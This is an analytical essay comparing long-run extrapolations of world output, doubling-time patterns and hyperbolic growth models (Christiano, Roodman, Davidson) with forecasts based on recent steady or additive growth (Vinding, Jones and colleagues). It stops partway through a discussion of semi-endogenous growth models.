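# Long patterns against recent trends: whether extrapolating doubling times is less speculative than extrapolating recent growth

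## What is being extrapolated, and what "speculative" means

Long-run growth forecasters estimate how large the world economy will be decades or centuries from now. They usually start by extrapolating from some period of the record of gross world product (GWP), the total output of all countries in a year, and their results depend heavily on which period they choose. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year since the 1970s, more slowly than in the 1960s. But over the last two thousand years, as far as anyone can reconstruct, growth has become many times faster.

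In a 2017 blog post, "Hyperbolic growth", Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, argued for extrapolating from the longer record. He granted that this is speculative, but claimed that it is "less speculative" than assuming that the slowing growth of the previous four decades will continue indefinitely. His evidence was a list of how long each doubling of world output had taken since the year 0. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from his rounded doubling times.

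| Length of the doubling (years) | Ended in | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1000 | 0.07% |
| 600 | 1570 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 1765 | 0.35% |
| 100 | 1860 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 1900 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 1940 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1960 | 3.5% |
| 15 | 1975 | 4.6% |
| 20 | 1995 | 3.5% |
| over 20 | unfinished in 2017 | below 3.5% |

The doubling times shorten from a thousand years to fifteen and then lengthen again. Christiano did not dispute the lengthening, and he agreed that forty years is a long time. He still thought that "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing". He sketched a schedule it might follow, with a 20-year doubling ending in 2025, then doublings of 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, and then a half-year doubling ending in June 2043. He had little idea whether this sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. Elsewhere in the post he estimated that the economy would be doubling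 every few years in something like 20 to 80 years. In a 2020 discussion he called the post imprecise. He said the schedule was still roughly his single most likely guess, but agreed that any specific course of events was unlikely.

### Growth rates, doubling times and the shapes of curves

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. If the rate holds steady, the doubling time is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, output would double in about 22 years (0.69 / 0.031). The next step in Christiano's sketch is a doubling in ten years, which needs growth of about 7% a year. The earliest of his three versions is therefore already behind schedule, but this is not evidence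 about the other two.

Growth is exponential when its rate, and therefore its doubling time, stays the same. An economy of size 100 that doubles every 20 years reaches 200 after 20 years, 400 after 40 and 800 after 60. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, warns against the everyday use of "exponential" for anything that speeds up. The human economy has not grown exponentially in the strict sense, because on average it doubled faster as it got bigger.

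Growth with a rising percentage rate is superexponential. Suppose an economy grows by 1% a year now, 2% a century from now and 3% a century after that. The corresponding doubling time falls from about 70 years to 35 and then to 23. Output becomes enormous but remains finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth is the special case in which the growth rate rises as a power of the level of output. If the first doubling takes 40 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an economy of size 100 reaches 200 after 40 years, 400 after 60, 800 after 70 and 1,600 after 75. The doubling times add up to no more than 80 years, so the formula puts output at infinity in year 80. Christiano's sketch has nearly this form, and repeatedly halving its last step would put output at infinity around the end of 2043. No real economy can follow such a curve to its end, so anyone who extends it has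 to assume that growth will depart from the curve before then.

Well before that point, the economy in Christiano's sketch passes a threshold that has become standard in this debate, when it doubles in two years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses "explosive growth" to mean GWP growth above 30% a year, or a doubling in under three years.

### The disputed last row

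A reader of the post objected that the last doubling in the list, which Christiano had marked as unfinished, was already complete. The reader wrote that reported GWP had grown from 33 trillion dollars in 1995 to 78 trillion in 2014, more than doubling in less than twenty years. Christiano thanked the reader for the catch and explained that he had used a series with lower growth than the reported figures.

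The series comes from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* by the Berkeley economist De Long (1998), who multiplied estimates of the world's population by estimates of output per head. He published more than one version, and his preferred one gives the economy credit for new kinds of goods. De Long reckoned that about three-quarters of world spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the rise in output per head since then by a further four, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. Christiano used the version without this adjustment. De Long named that version "ex-Nordhaus", after the economist William Nordhaus, who had argued that the usual measures badly understate growth because they ignore new goods. Christiano had more confidence that the narrower measure, which is closer to how much food an economy could produce, meant the same thing in the year 1000 as in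 1995.

Between the years 1 and 2000, output rises roughly 560-fold on the ex-Nordhaus figures and 2,200-fold on De Long's preferred ones, a difference of about two doublings. All of the extra growth falls after 1800. By using the ex-Nordhaus figures, Christiano made the modern speed-up look smaller than De Long believed it to be, so he cannot have picked the series to support his conclusion.

The disputed last row should probably read "about 20" rather than "over 20". In World Bank figures at constant prices, output rose from 65.6 trillion dollars in 1995 to 133.0 trillion in 2015, so it doubled in almost exactly twenty years. In Roodman's figures, it doubled between 2000 and 2019. De Long's table stops at 2000, but if the ex-Nordhaus pace of its last five years had continued, the doubling would have taken about 21 years. The reader's 78 trillion was evidently in different prices from the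 33 trillion, since Roodman puts output at only 74 trillion as late as 2019 in the 1990 prices that De Long used. This small correction changes the description of recent growth from still slowing to having slowed once, after 1975, and stayed roughly level since.

### Holding the doubling time steady, or extending its change

"Extrapolating doubling times" can mean two different procedures. A forecaster may take the latest doubling time, 20 years, and assume that every later doubling will also take 20 years. This is ordinary trend extrapolation, equivalent to assuming growth of 3.5% a year forever. Or the forecaster may look at how doubling times have changed and extend that change, as Christiano did. By the middle of 2043, the economy would be about 1.9 times its 2025 size if the doubling time stayed constant, and 32 times its 2025 size in Christiano's sketch.

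Here, "doubling-time extrapolation" means extending the change in doubling times. Christiano uses this procedure, and so does *1960*, a Slate Star Codex blog essay. *1960* plots the economy's doubling time against the date, on logarithmic scales, and finds for most of history a nearly straight line heading for a doubling time of zero early in the 21st century.

A forecaster who extends the change in doubling times must still choose how far back to start. The rows since 1960 show doublings lengthening from 15 years to 20 or so, and extending only that change gives ever slower growth. This is roughly the forecast Christiano attacked when he wrote of extrapolating forty years of slowing growth. He was therefore comparing a long window with a short one, using much the same method for both. He left out steady growth at about today's rate, which lies between the two forecasts and which many people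 would regard as the natural default. "Recent-trend extrapolation" usually covers both the steady and the slowing forecast, but an argument against endless slowing is not automatically an argument against steady growth.

AI Impacts analyzes the same ex-Nordhaus figures in *Historical economic growth trends*. Growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long trend, and AI Impacts finds it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or the recent stagnation.

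### Four things "speculative" can mean

People call a forecast speculative when it rests on little data or poor data, when it needs many assumptions to get from the data to the conclusion, or when it simply sounds strange. A forecast can have one of these faults without the others, and whether the long trend or the recent trend gives the more speculative forecast depends on which fault is meant.

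Christiano has a case that the long pattern rests on more data than the recent trend if data is counted in doublings. His list has nine complete doublings, of which one falls in the slow period since 1975, or two if the disputed row is complete. But the slow period has more measurements, with a figure for every year, while De Long's table has eleven estimates for the whole of the first millennium.

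The recent trend has better data. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* explains that the long series in common use today combines World Bank data from 1990 onwards, growth rates from the Maddison Project (a collaboration of economic historians) back to 1820, and growth rates from an older database by the economist Angus Maddison back to the year 1. The older the figures, the more they are reconstructions. Davidson would put more weight on the recent trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and shift weight towards the longer series for longer horizons. This is more favourable to Christiano's claim than it may look, since that claim was about the indefinite future.

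Assumptions are harder to count. Extending the long acceleration requires assuming that its causes still operate, even though richer societies now have fewer children and more output no longer brings more people. It also requires assuming that the curve keeps its shape at growth rates no country has ever recorded. Extending the recent trend requires assuming that the conditions of a few decades will last, when those of earlier periods did not. Christiano later used "fewer assumptions" as an argument in its own right. In the discussion under Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he objected that a model with three separate exponential periods has many more adjustable numbers than one with a single noisy acceleration, so one should expect it to fit better for that reason alone.

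The last sense of "speculative" is "strange". An economy that doubles in six months is unlike anything in living memory, while everyone is used to 3% growth. In his best-known line, which applies only to this sense, Christiano wrote that having lived through a trend does not make it more responsible to extend it, "it just makes it feel more like common sense". He is right. Growth of 3% a year would have sounded absurd in 1700, but that would have been a bad reason to reject it.

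But there can also be a good reason to prefer the recent trend, because the decades people remember are also the ones statistical offices measured, so the data are better. The remark doesn't address whether nine rough doublings outweigh two well-measured ones, or which forecast assumes more. Another commenter on the post pressed him on this point, asking what stronger reasons there were to expect faster growth and suggesting that growth may already have peaked. If "less speculative" is to describe more than how a forecast feels, the claim needs other support.

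### Where the positions part

Those who side with Christiano hold that the long acceleration is a real regularity that one can write as an equation and test, as Roodman has done. The opposing view is what Davidson calls the standard story. Income per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and people who hold this view expect similar growth for the rest of the century, perhaps a little faster or much slower.

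Others doubt that past growth follows one smooth curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes three long periods of roughly steady growth, each much faster than the last. This view does not rule out a sharp rise in growth this century, because a fourth period could follow, as Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out. Still others decline to choose a curve. They hold what Davidson calls the ignorance story, which is that growth has risen sharply before for reasons nobody understands well enough, so we should neither count on another rise nor rule it out.

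Much of the disagreement is about a few points of fact and method. Garfinkel thinks most of the figures for the premodern economy are too unreliable to show a long acceleration, and if he is right, the top half of Christiano's list is almost worthless as evidence. The slowdown since the 1960s may be a pause like earlier ones, or it may mark the end of whatever drove the acceleration. People also disagree about how much we can infer about a doubling that ends in 2050 from one that ended in 1570. And nine doublings may be too few to distinguish one kind of curve from another, even if the figures are accurate.

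## The case for extending the long acceleration

Christiano's case in *Hyperbolic growth* starts by measuring history in doublings of output instead of years. By that measure, about half of history falls in the rapid speed-ups around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Fast and slow periods of acceleration are then both common, so the recent slow one looks less exceptional. But a list of doublings supports a forecast only if something connects each doubling to the next. David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed an equation for that connection, a reason to expect it to hold, and a way to test it.

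### An equation for shrinking doubling times

The equation makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is output, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B is the scale exponent. If B is 0, the growth rate equals s at every size and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to world population, and their forecast was badly wrong.

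Under the equation, each doubling of output takes 2^(−B) times as long as the previous one. When an economy grows from 200 to 400, its output at each stage is twice what it was at the matching stage of its growth from 100 to 200, so its growth rate is 2^B times as high. The second doubling therefore takes half as long as the first when B is 1, and about 0.68 times as long when B is 0.55.

If the next doubling takes D years and each later one takes r = 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, all future doublings together take D × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) years. For any B above 0, r is less than 1 and the sum is D / (1 − r), so infinitely many doublings would occur in a finite number of years.

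The last step is to replace D with something a forecaster can observe. Output rises by a small amount dy in a time of dy / (s × y^(1+B)). Adding up these times between y and 2y gives D = (1 − 2^(−B)) / (B × g), where g is the growth rate at the start. Dividing by 1 − r, which is the same as 1 − 2^(−B), cancels the top of the fraction:

time left = 1 / (B × g)

The table applies these formulas to an economy now growing at 3.1% a year, the International Monetary Fund's figure for 2026.

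| | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling (years) | 22.4 | 18.6 | 16.1 |
| Second | 22.4 | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| Third | 22.4 | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Fifth | 22.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Time until infinite output | never | 59 | 32 |

Christiano's sketched schedule roughly halves each doubling time, which requires a B of about 1. AI Impacts likewise describes growth rates as rising roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. Christiano's own list suggests a smaller B of about 0.63. Counting its last row as 20 years, doubling times fell from 1,000 years to 20 in nine steps, an average factor of 0.65 per step. If a 20-year doubling ended in 2025 and B were 0.55, the next three would take about 14, 9 and 6 years, and the formula would reach infinity around 2068 instead of 2043.

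The usual explanation for why a bigger economy would grow faster is that ideas, unlike tools or land, can be used by everyone at once. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, as building a second copy of the economy would, and the better technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation therefore has four times as much to reinvest. Each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. A generation later, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764, a 49-fold increase.

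This gives a reason to expect the curve, beyond its fit to the data. The same equations are standard in growth economics, except that economists usually assume a fixed rate of technical progress, which is why their models produce steady growth. However, the example assumes that extra output leads to more people, which is no longer true in rich countries.

### History as one path of a random process

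Most researchers who fitted the equation before Roodman solved it for a smooth path of output over time, then adjusted the path to pass close to the historical figures. This method treats every gap between a figure and the curve as an isolated error, so a plague that halves output in one century has no effect on modeled output in the next. In a real economy, the loss would last because fewer people would have fewer ideas, which would delay every later doubling.

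Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds such accidents into the process. He wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it to a preprint server in May 2026, and its data end in 2019. In simplified form his model is:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ allows for steady decay or natural increase. Shocks continually change the level of output from which later growth starts, so recorded history is one of many paths the same process could have produced. In one of Roodman's simulated histories, output explodes by 3000 BCE, perhaps because someone invented the wheel a thousand years earlier. In others, it still has not exploded by 5000 CE.

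Roodman fits the model by using each observation as the starting point for predicting the next. He calculates how probable each possible level of output would be at the later date, then chooses the values of B and the other constants that make the whole observed sequence most probable. This method works even when the gaps between observations are very uneven, as they are here, with 5,000 years between the first two and nine years between the last two. The economist Michael Kremer also predicted each observation from the one before in a 1993 study of population, but his statistical model was inconsistent across gaps of different lengths, because two five-year steps did not add up to one ten-year step.

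Roodman compared the two methods on artificial histories he had generated from his own model, so he knew the true B. His estimates typically missed it by about 0.05 and those from Kremer's method by about 0.14. He acknowledges that his method was bound to do better on histories generated this way. He also chose the form of the random shocks partly because it let him solve the equation exactly, and he warns that this may misstate how erratic history has been.

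For gross world product since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A B of 0, which would mean steady exponential growth, is about eleven standard errors below that estimate. Most observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the paths he simulates from 10,000 BCE. When the simulations start from output in 2019, half of the paths reach infinity by 2047, with a standard error of eight years on that date.

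These results depend somewhat on the choice of data. Roodman only mildly prefers the sample that starts in 10,000 BCE and has one figure per decade after 1950. If he goes back a million years and uses annual figures after 1950, B is 0.52 and the median date is 2060. With one figure per decade instead, B is 0.63 and the median date is 2041. The dates differ by about two decades, but B is well above 0 in every version.

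The model's close match to history is weaker evidence than it looks, because Roodman fitted the model to the same observations he compared it with. When he fits it only to earlier data and predicts the next figure, actual output is unusually high compared with the prediction during the industrial revolution and unusually low in recent decades. The model also does badly on output per person, where the typical path simulated from 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE. When he starts the million-year version at its beginning, it gives a 98% chance that humanity never takes off. Roodman suggests that either people are here to notice because they were lucky or the model leaves out a great deal, and he thinks the second is certainly true.

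Roodman's estimate of B summarizes his evidence better than the date of 2047 does. By the formula for the time left, an economy 28 years from infinity with a B of 0.55 should be growing at about 6.5% a year. Davidson reports that the model's median prediction for 2020 was about 7%, roughly double the world economy's growth rate before the pandemic. The model accounts for the size of the economy but not for its recent growth, so its forecasts start from a growth rate higher than the actual one. If the same equation starts from the actual rate of 3.1%, it gives a date in the 2080s.

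He also calculates that the chance of output never exploding, given its level in 2019, is about 1 in 10^69. This is not a realistic probability, because the calculation allows for bad luck but treats the estimated constants as exact and ignores the possibility that the equation is wrong or no longer applies.

### What to make of infinity

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but it did not. Even so, he does not expect infinite output. Following the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, he treats a prediction of infinity as a sign that a model has been pushed beyond the conditions it suits, and that something it leaves out is about to matter.

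Roodman names three candidates. New ideas take time to spread, but the equation lets each improvement affect the whole world instantly. The model also holds fixed how much people consume and invest, though people change these habits when their circumstances change. And production uses energy and natural resources, which are limited. The delay in spreading ideas would keep output finite but still allow it to become enormous.

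The third could reverse the result. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. The takeoff came about a thousand years earlier than without this change, but the same feedback that produced it then ran down the resources, and output fell to nothing.

Roodman therefore draws two conclusions from the infinity. The first is that output may rise enormously if the long pattern continues, and he considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause. The second is that growth is unstable, since an economy whose growth feeds on its own size tends to move away from any steady path, upwards or downwards. This is a weaker claim than Christiano's forecast of renewed acceleration, because a collapse would fit it as well as a boom would. It really counts only against a long continuation of steady growth.

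The equation predicts infinite output, which is impossible. A critic can object that the model is therefore false and that there is no reason to believe its other predictions. The economist Robert Solow made fun of growth models in which output passes "any stated bound before Christmas". Davidson replies that many good theories hold only within limits. Newton's mechanics fails for objects moving near the speed of light, but engineers still use it to build bridges. Growth will certainly hit physical limits one day, so the equation must fail eventually, but that does not imply that it has failed already. Davidson adds that some growth models predict ever-faster growth without predicting infinite output.

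Davidson is right that the infinity does not refute the equation. The disputed forecasts also stop far short of it. With B at 0.55 and growth starting at 3.1%, the equation reaches 30% growth when output is about 60 times its present level, after roughly six more doublings.

The comparison with Newton is too generous to the hyperbolic equation, though. Physicists know where Newton's mechanics stops working because they have measured what happens on both sides of the boundary, but nobody knows at what growth rate the equation stops working. Growth of world output has never stayed above about 5% for long, so a forecast of 30% relies on the equation at about six times the highest rate at which anyone has been able to test it. If it breaks down at 5%, it may describe the past very well and still be useless for forecasting this century.

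### What earlier observers would have got wrong

Growth of 30% a year is also far outside anything on record, and many people would dismiss it simply because of that. Davidson responds by considering how well the same reasoning would have worked in the past. In the figures Roodman uses, growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At either of the first two dates, someone who assumed that growth would stay within its observed range would eventually have been wrong by a factor of ten. Someone in 1400 who expected growth to rise only as slowly as before would also have been wrong, because the first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second took about five hundred.

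If a rule has failed repeatedly over the period for which there are data, nobody should use it to put the chance of faster growth near zero. But those failures are a much weaker reason to expect another rise. Growth cannot go on increasing tenfold forever, so the rule will be right for some generation, and we cannot tell from past failures whether that generation is ours. The examples are also chosen with hindsight, since in most centuries a prediction that growth would not rise tenfold within a hundred years would have been correct.

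The same test also counts against extending the acceleration. Under the hyperbolic equation, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before growth becomes infinite, so each tenfold rise in the rate should take a tenth as long as the one before, whatever the value of B. After a rise that took five hundred years, the next should have taken about fifty. An observer in the early twentieth century who knew these dates and trusted the equation would have expected 30% growth by the 1950s. The dates are rough, but the prediction would still be wrong if they were off by several decades.

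Christiano imagines a forecaster in 10,000 BCE who notices that the world economy doubles every 4,000 years and predicts the industrial revolution "a few doublings from now". He thinks this would have been a fairly good estimate. But on Roodman's figures, output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $741 billion in 1820, nearly nine doublings. At 4,000 years each, these would have taken about 35,000 years, roughly three times as long as they actually took. The forecaster would have needed to know how quickly doubling times shrink, which depends on B. With a B of 0.55, projected output becomes infinite around the year 2600, and with a B of 1 it does so around 2000 BCE. Modern forecasters' real advantage is that they have a historical record from which to choose between such values, which nobody had in 10,000 BCE.

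In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, draws a weaker conclusion from the long record than Christiano does. He responds to the objection that the world does not change as fast as forecasts of radical technology require by arguing that growth looks steady only over the last couple of centuries. Over the whole of economic history it has mostly accelerated, and the recent steadiness could be a "blip". He overstates the length of the blip for world output. Its growth rate was well under 1% a year two hundred years ago and kept rising until the third quarter of the twentieth century. The pause in acceleration is closer to fifty years, which helps his argument, although growth in income per head levelled off much earlier in the richest countries.

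Karnofsky presents this as a point about the burden of proof and says there are good reasons not to rely heavily on Roodman's projection as a forecast. In an email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky described extrapolations of economic growth that point to a singularity, or at least a new growth mode, this century as "the most naive" ones. He used them to argue that such a change should not need extraordinary evidence before anyone takes it seriously. This argument does not depend on the hyperbolic equation being correct. On his blog, Cold Takes, he calls the fit between past data and smooth acceleration "reasonable (though ambiguous)" and argues that his case would be only somewhat weaker if growth had instead risen in a few separate jumps.

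## The case for extending the recent trend

Christiano argued against extending forty years of slowing world growth. People who trust the recent trend can point to a longer and steadier record, the growth of income per head in the richest countries. Davidson reports that output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, and by about 2% a year since 1900. By 2016 it was roughly 14 times its 1870 level, which is nearly four doublings of about 38 years each. World output has doubled only about twice since 1975. Total world output and US output per person are different quantities, but the evidence for steady growth is not negligible even when counted in doublings, as Christiano prefers.

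### Why the richest countries matter most

The United States is a frontier economy, one of the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes. Many economists split the growth of world output into three parts: income growth at the frontier, catch-up by poorer countries, and population growth. Catch-up can be very fast because poor countries can adopt existing machines and methods, but it ends when they reach the frontier. World output therefore cannot accelerate for long unless the frontier does too. On this view, world output kept accelerating into the 1960s only because other countries were catching up.

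Frontier growth has also stayed level while the effort behind it rose. Rich countries have greatly increased the share of their income spent on research. In the United States, women and black Americans entered professions that had largely excluded them. By one estimate Davidson cites, this better use of talent accounts for 20 to 40% of the growth in output per person over about sixty years. Such gains cannot be repeated indefinitely. They make the absence of acceleration more striking, but they also suggest that growth would have slowed without them. That weakens the case for expecting 2% growth to continue without further gains of this kind.

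Total growth plausibly stays so steady despite dramatic inventions because people spend a shrinking share of their income on the products of fast-improving industries. Further improvement in those industries then adds less to the total. In a review of Davidson's report, quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, the economist Ben Jones describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one combine harvester. Corn became much cheaper as a result, and farming shrank from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent.

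The data are also much better than the ancient figures, and they describe the kind of economy whose future is in question, one with research laboratories, mass schooling and modern finance. But Davidson found clear acceleration in American, English and French series that begin in 1700 or 1800. Growth looks steady only from about 1900, so extending the frontier trend still means choosing to leave out the earlier period, when growth sped up.

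### What forecasters expect

Economists mostly expect the steady record to continue. In the most comprehensive survey of growth to 2100 that Davidson could find, the experts' mean forecast was that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. The range is still wide, since over 75 years, growth of 2.1% makes people 4.8 times as rich, while growth one standard deviation lower or higher makes them 2.1 or 10.6 times as rich.

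Davidson gives three reasons for caution. First, few of these experts specialised in long-run forecasts of world output, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. Second, the survey included growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent American growth, but nothing about the longer acceleration or technologies that might restart it. Third, it had no questions about explosive growth or any other outcome they considered less than 10% likely. The second reason seems the most serious, because if people forecast more of the same after a survey shows them the recent trend, their answers are not independent evidence that the trend is the right guide.

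The formal projections have a similar weakness. Most of the models Davidson examined make the usual assumption that technology progresses at a fixed rate, so they show what steady progress would imply but give no reason to expect it.

Newer forecasts mostly address a narrower question, how much artificial intelligence will add to growth. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate of an extra 1.5% a year and another from the same year of 2.8%. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe a much wider range, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 2% to American output over a decade, to others who think world growth above 30% a year is plausible. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) argues that published estimates are generally too low because they rely on historical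 data that treat AI as ordinary information technology. The dispute over recent trends therefore also arises within this narrower question.

Past growth forecasts have been both too low and too high. After the Second World War, many economists expected the American economy to stagnate, and the economic historian Fogel (2005) found that the forecasts of that time were uniformly too pessimistic. In 1970 and 1971, after two decades of fast growth, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers projected that output per hour would rise by 2.8% and 3% a year indefinitely, but productivity growth then slowed.

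### The argument that growth has already peaked

The commenter who suggested to Christiano that growth may have peaked was quoting *The future of growth*, an essay by the writer Magnus Vinding (2017). Vinding argued that world output grew by about 6% in 1965 and had since doubled three times, but was now growing by only about 3.5%. Throughout earlier economic history, apart from rare fluctuations, three doublings had brought faster growth. He called the reversal apparently unprecedented and concluded that it would be overconfident to assign a probability above about 90% to growth ever exceeding its past peak. This is a good reply to Christiano because it also measures history in doublings, and the slowdown covers a substantial share of those doublings despite being short in calendar time.

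Vinding declared the third doubling complete too early. A table in the original version of the essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), shows output rising from 36 trillion dollars in 1997 to 72 trillion in 2012. That would take growth of 4.7% a year, but the table gives rates of 4.0% and 3.5% for those two years. The 2012 figure is probably in different prices from the 1997 figure, a mistake that another reader of Christiano's post also made. On Roodman's figures, the third doubling ended around 2019. The correction doesn't weaken the argument, since growth was closer to 3% by then.

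The choice of 1965 matters more. That year was close to the peak of recorded growth, so almost any later year looks slow beside it. Christiano's list gives averages over whole doublings, but its last doubling is unfinished. On World Bank figures, that doubling ended around 2015 and took about 20 years, the same as the one that ended in 1960, three places earlier in the list. This is unusual, because every earlier doubling that can be compared this way took at most half as long as the one three places before it. But it shows that growth levelled off across three doublings rather than fell. The economist Jim O'Neill (2020) likewise put world growth at around 3.5% a year in both the 2000s and the 2010s, slightly above the 3.3% of the 1980s and 1990s.

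Vinding has restated the claim more cautiously. In his 2022 update, he lowers his figure for current growth to about 3% and writes that the pattern "tentatively suggests" no sustained return to much higher rates. In a later essay, *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, he calls the decline across doublings "weak inductive evidence" and relies on combining it with other signs of slowing, such as machines that already work close to their maximum efficiency. One of his other arguments has failed. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (Vinding 2021), he wrote that the growth in computing power used for the largest AI training runs did not appear to have continued after 2018, but a 2023 forecast in Cunningham's table has that computing power doubling every six months.

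Vinding also argues that growth must eventually peak, citing a calculation by Hanson. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years for three thousand years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy equal to one person at today's standard of living. This rules out both steady growth and acceleration continuing forever. But three thousand years is 200 doublings, so the calculation does not help much in choosing between forecasts for the next three or four doublings.

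### Equal percentages or equal steps

"Continue the recent trend" can mean at least three things. The growth rate could stay where it is today. It could keep falling, as in a projection in Vinding's original essay where the decline mirrors the rise before 1965 and world growth reaches 1.8% in 2037 and 1% in 2082. Or the economy could keep adding the same amount each year, so that the growth rate falls slowly as the total grows.

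In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) make a strong case that productivity has followed the third pattern. They study total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, which economists use as a rough measure of technology. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5% growth at first. After forty years productivity had doubled, so the same increase was only 1.25% growth, and after sixty years it was 1%.

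Here the scale exponent B from the previous section is −1, because the growth rate halves each time the level doubles. Each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the one before, first 40 years and then 80.

The economists fitted both patterns to data from 1947 to 1983 and projected them to 2019. The equal-percentage projection was well above actual productivity, while the equal-step projection stayed close to it. They also ran a longer test on data from 1890 to 2022. They started with a 90% probability on equal percentages and updated it according to how well each model forecast productivity ten years ahead. The data were inconclusive up to 1960, but by the 1980s nearly all the probability had moved to equal steps. Equal steps also gave better forecasts in 22 of 23 countries.

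The test compares only two models, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a curve that bends upwards more gently than the exponential. Still, the test changes how the famous steadiness of American growth looks, because a growth rate that rises and then falls can average out to a nearly constant rate. Their estimate of the percentage trend is about 1.5% a year until the 1930s, then about 2%, and it declines from the 1970s.

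In the example below, productivity starts at 100 and grows either by equal percentages (1% a year) or by equal steps (1 point a year). Income per person rises faster than productivity because better technology makes it worthwhile to install more machines. If capital receives a third of income, a common assumption, income per person rises in proportion to productivity to the power 1.5.

| Years from now | Productivity, equal percentages | Productivity, equal steps | Income per person, equal percentages | Income per person, equal steps |
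|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 128 | 125 | 145 | 140 |
| 50 | 164 | 150 | 211 | 184 |
| 75 | 211 | 175 | 306 | 232 |

The two forecasts are almost the same after 25 years, but after 75 years people are about three times as rich as today under one and 2.3 times as rich under the other. The gap would have been much wider starting from the faster growth of 1947, because 75 years of 2.5% growth multiplies productivity by 6.4, while adding the first year's gain 75 times multiplies it by only 2.9.

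Professional forecasters already seem to have adjusted to this. The ten-year productivity forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which begin in 1992, fit growth in equal steps much better than growth by equal percentages. So do most of the White House's forecasts, except for a run of optimistic forecasts between 2017 and 2021.

But around the 1930s the American step rose to more than three times its earlier size, and neither model could have predicted this from earlier data. Jones and colleagues describe productivity at the frontier as growing in three roughly straight lines, from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930, and from 1930 until now. Someone who extended the line in 1920 would have followed the best available pattern and badly underestimated productivity in the following decades.

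### Why steady growth needs an exact value

The main theoretical objection to extending steady growth is that economists have found it very hard to explain why growth should be steady. Suppose a fixed number of researchers work on improving technology. As they succeed, new discoveries take more work because they have already made the easier ones, an effect economists call "fishing out". They also have better tools and more knowledge to work with, which economists call "standing on shoulders".

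The first effect slows progress and the second speeds it up. Technology improves at a constant percentage rate only if the two cancel exactly, so B, applied to technology, must equal 0. If B is even slightly negative, growth slows towards zero, and if it is even slightly positive, growth is hyperbolic. There is no obvious reason for the effects to balance, because one depends on how many easy discoveries there are and the other on how useful new inventions are in research. Davidson compares expecting them to balance to expecting an even match between a tennis player with a broken arm and an opponent with a broken leg.

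The same difficulty appears in models where growth comes from machines or skills instead of research. In one early model, growth is steady only if doubling the capital per worker exactly doubles each worker's productivity. Solow wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck". Davidson cites a proof that a wide class of growth models needs a similarly exact condition for steady growth.

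Two kinds of model avoid the problem, but each has a price. In semi-endogenous growth models, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, ideas get harder to find and a growing number of researchers makes up for it. In the simplest version, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers times A^B, where A is the level of technology and B is negative. For growth to stay constant, the rise in researchers must offset the rise in difficulty, and this happens when

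growth rate of technology = growth rate of researchers / (−B)

If B is −0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology settles at 2% growth a year. This steady growth doesn't depend on B having an exact value, because the process corrects itself. If technology grows faster than 2%, the difficulty of research rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows back toward 2%.

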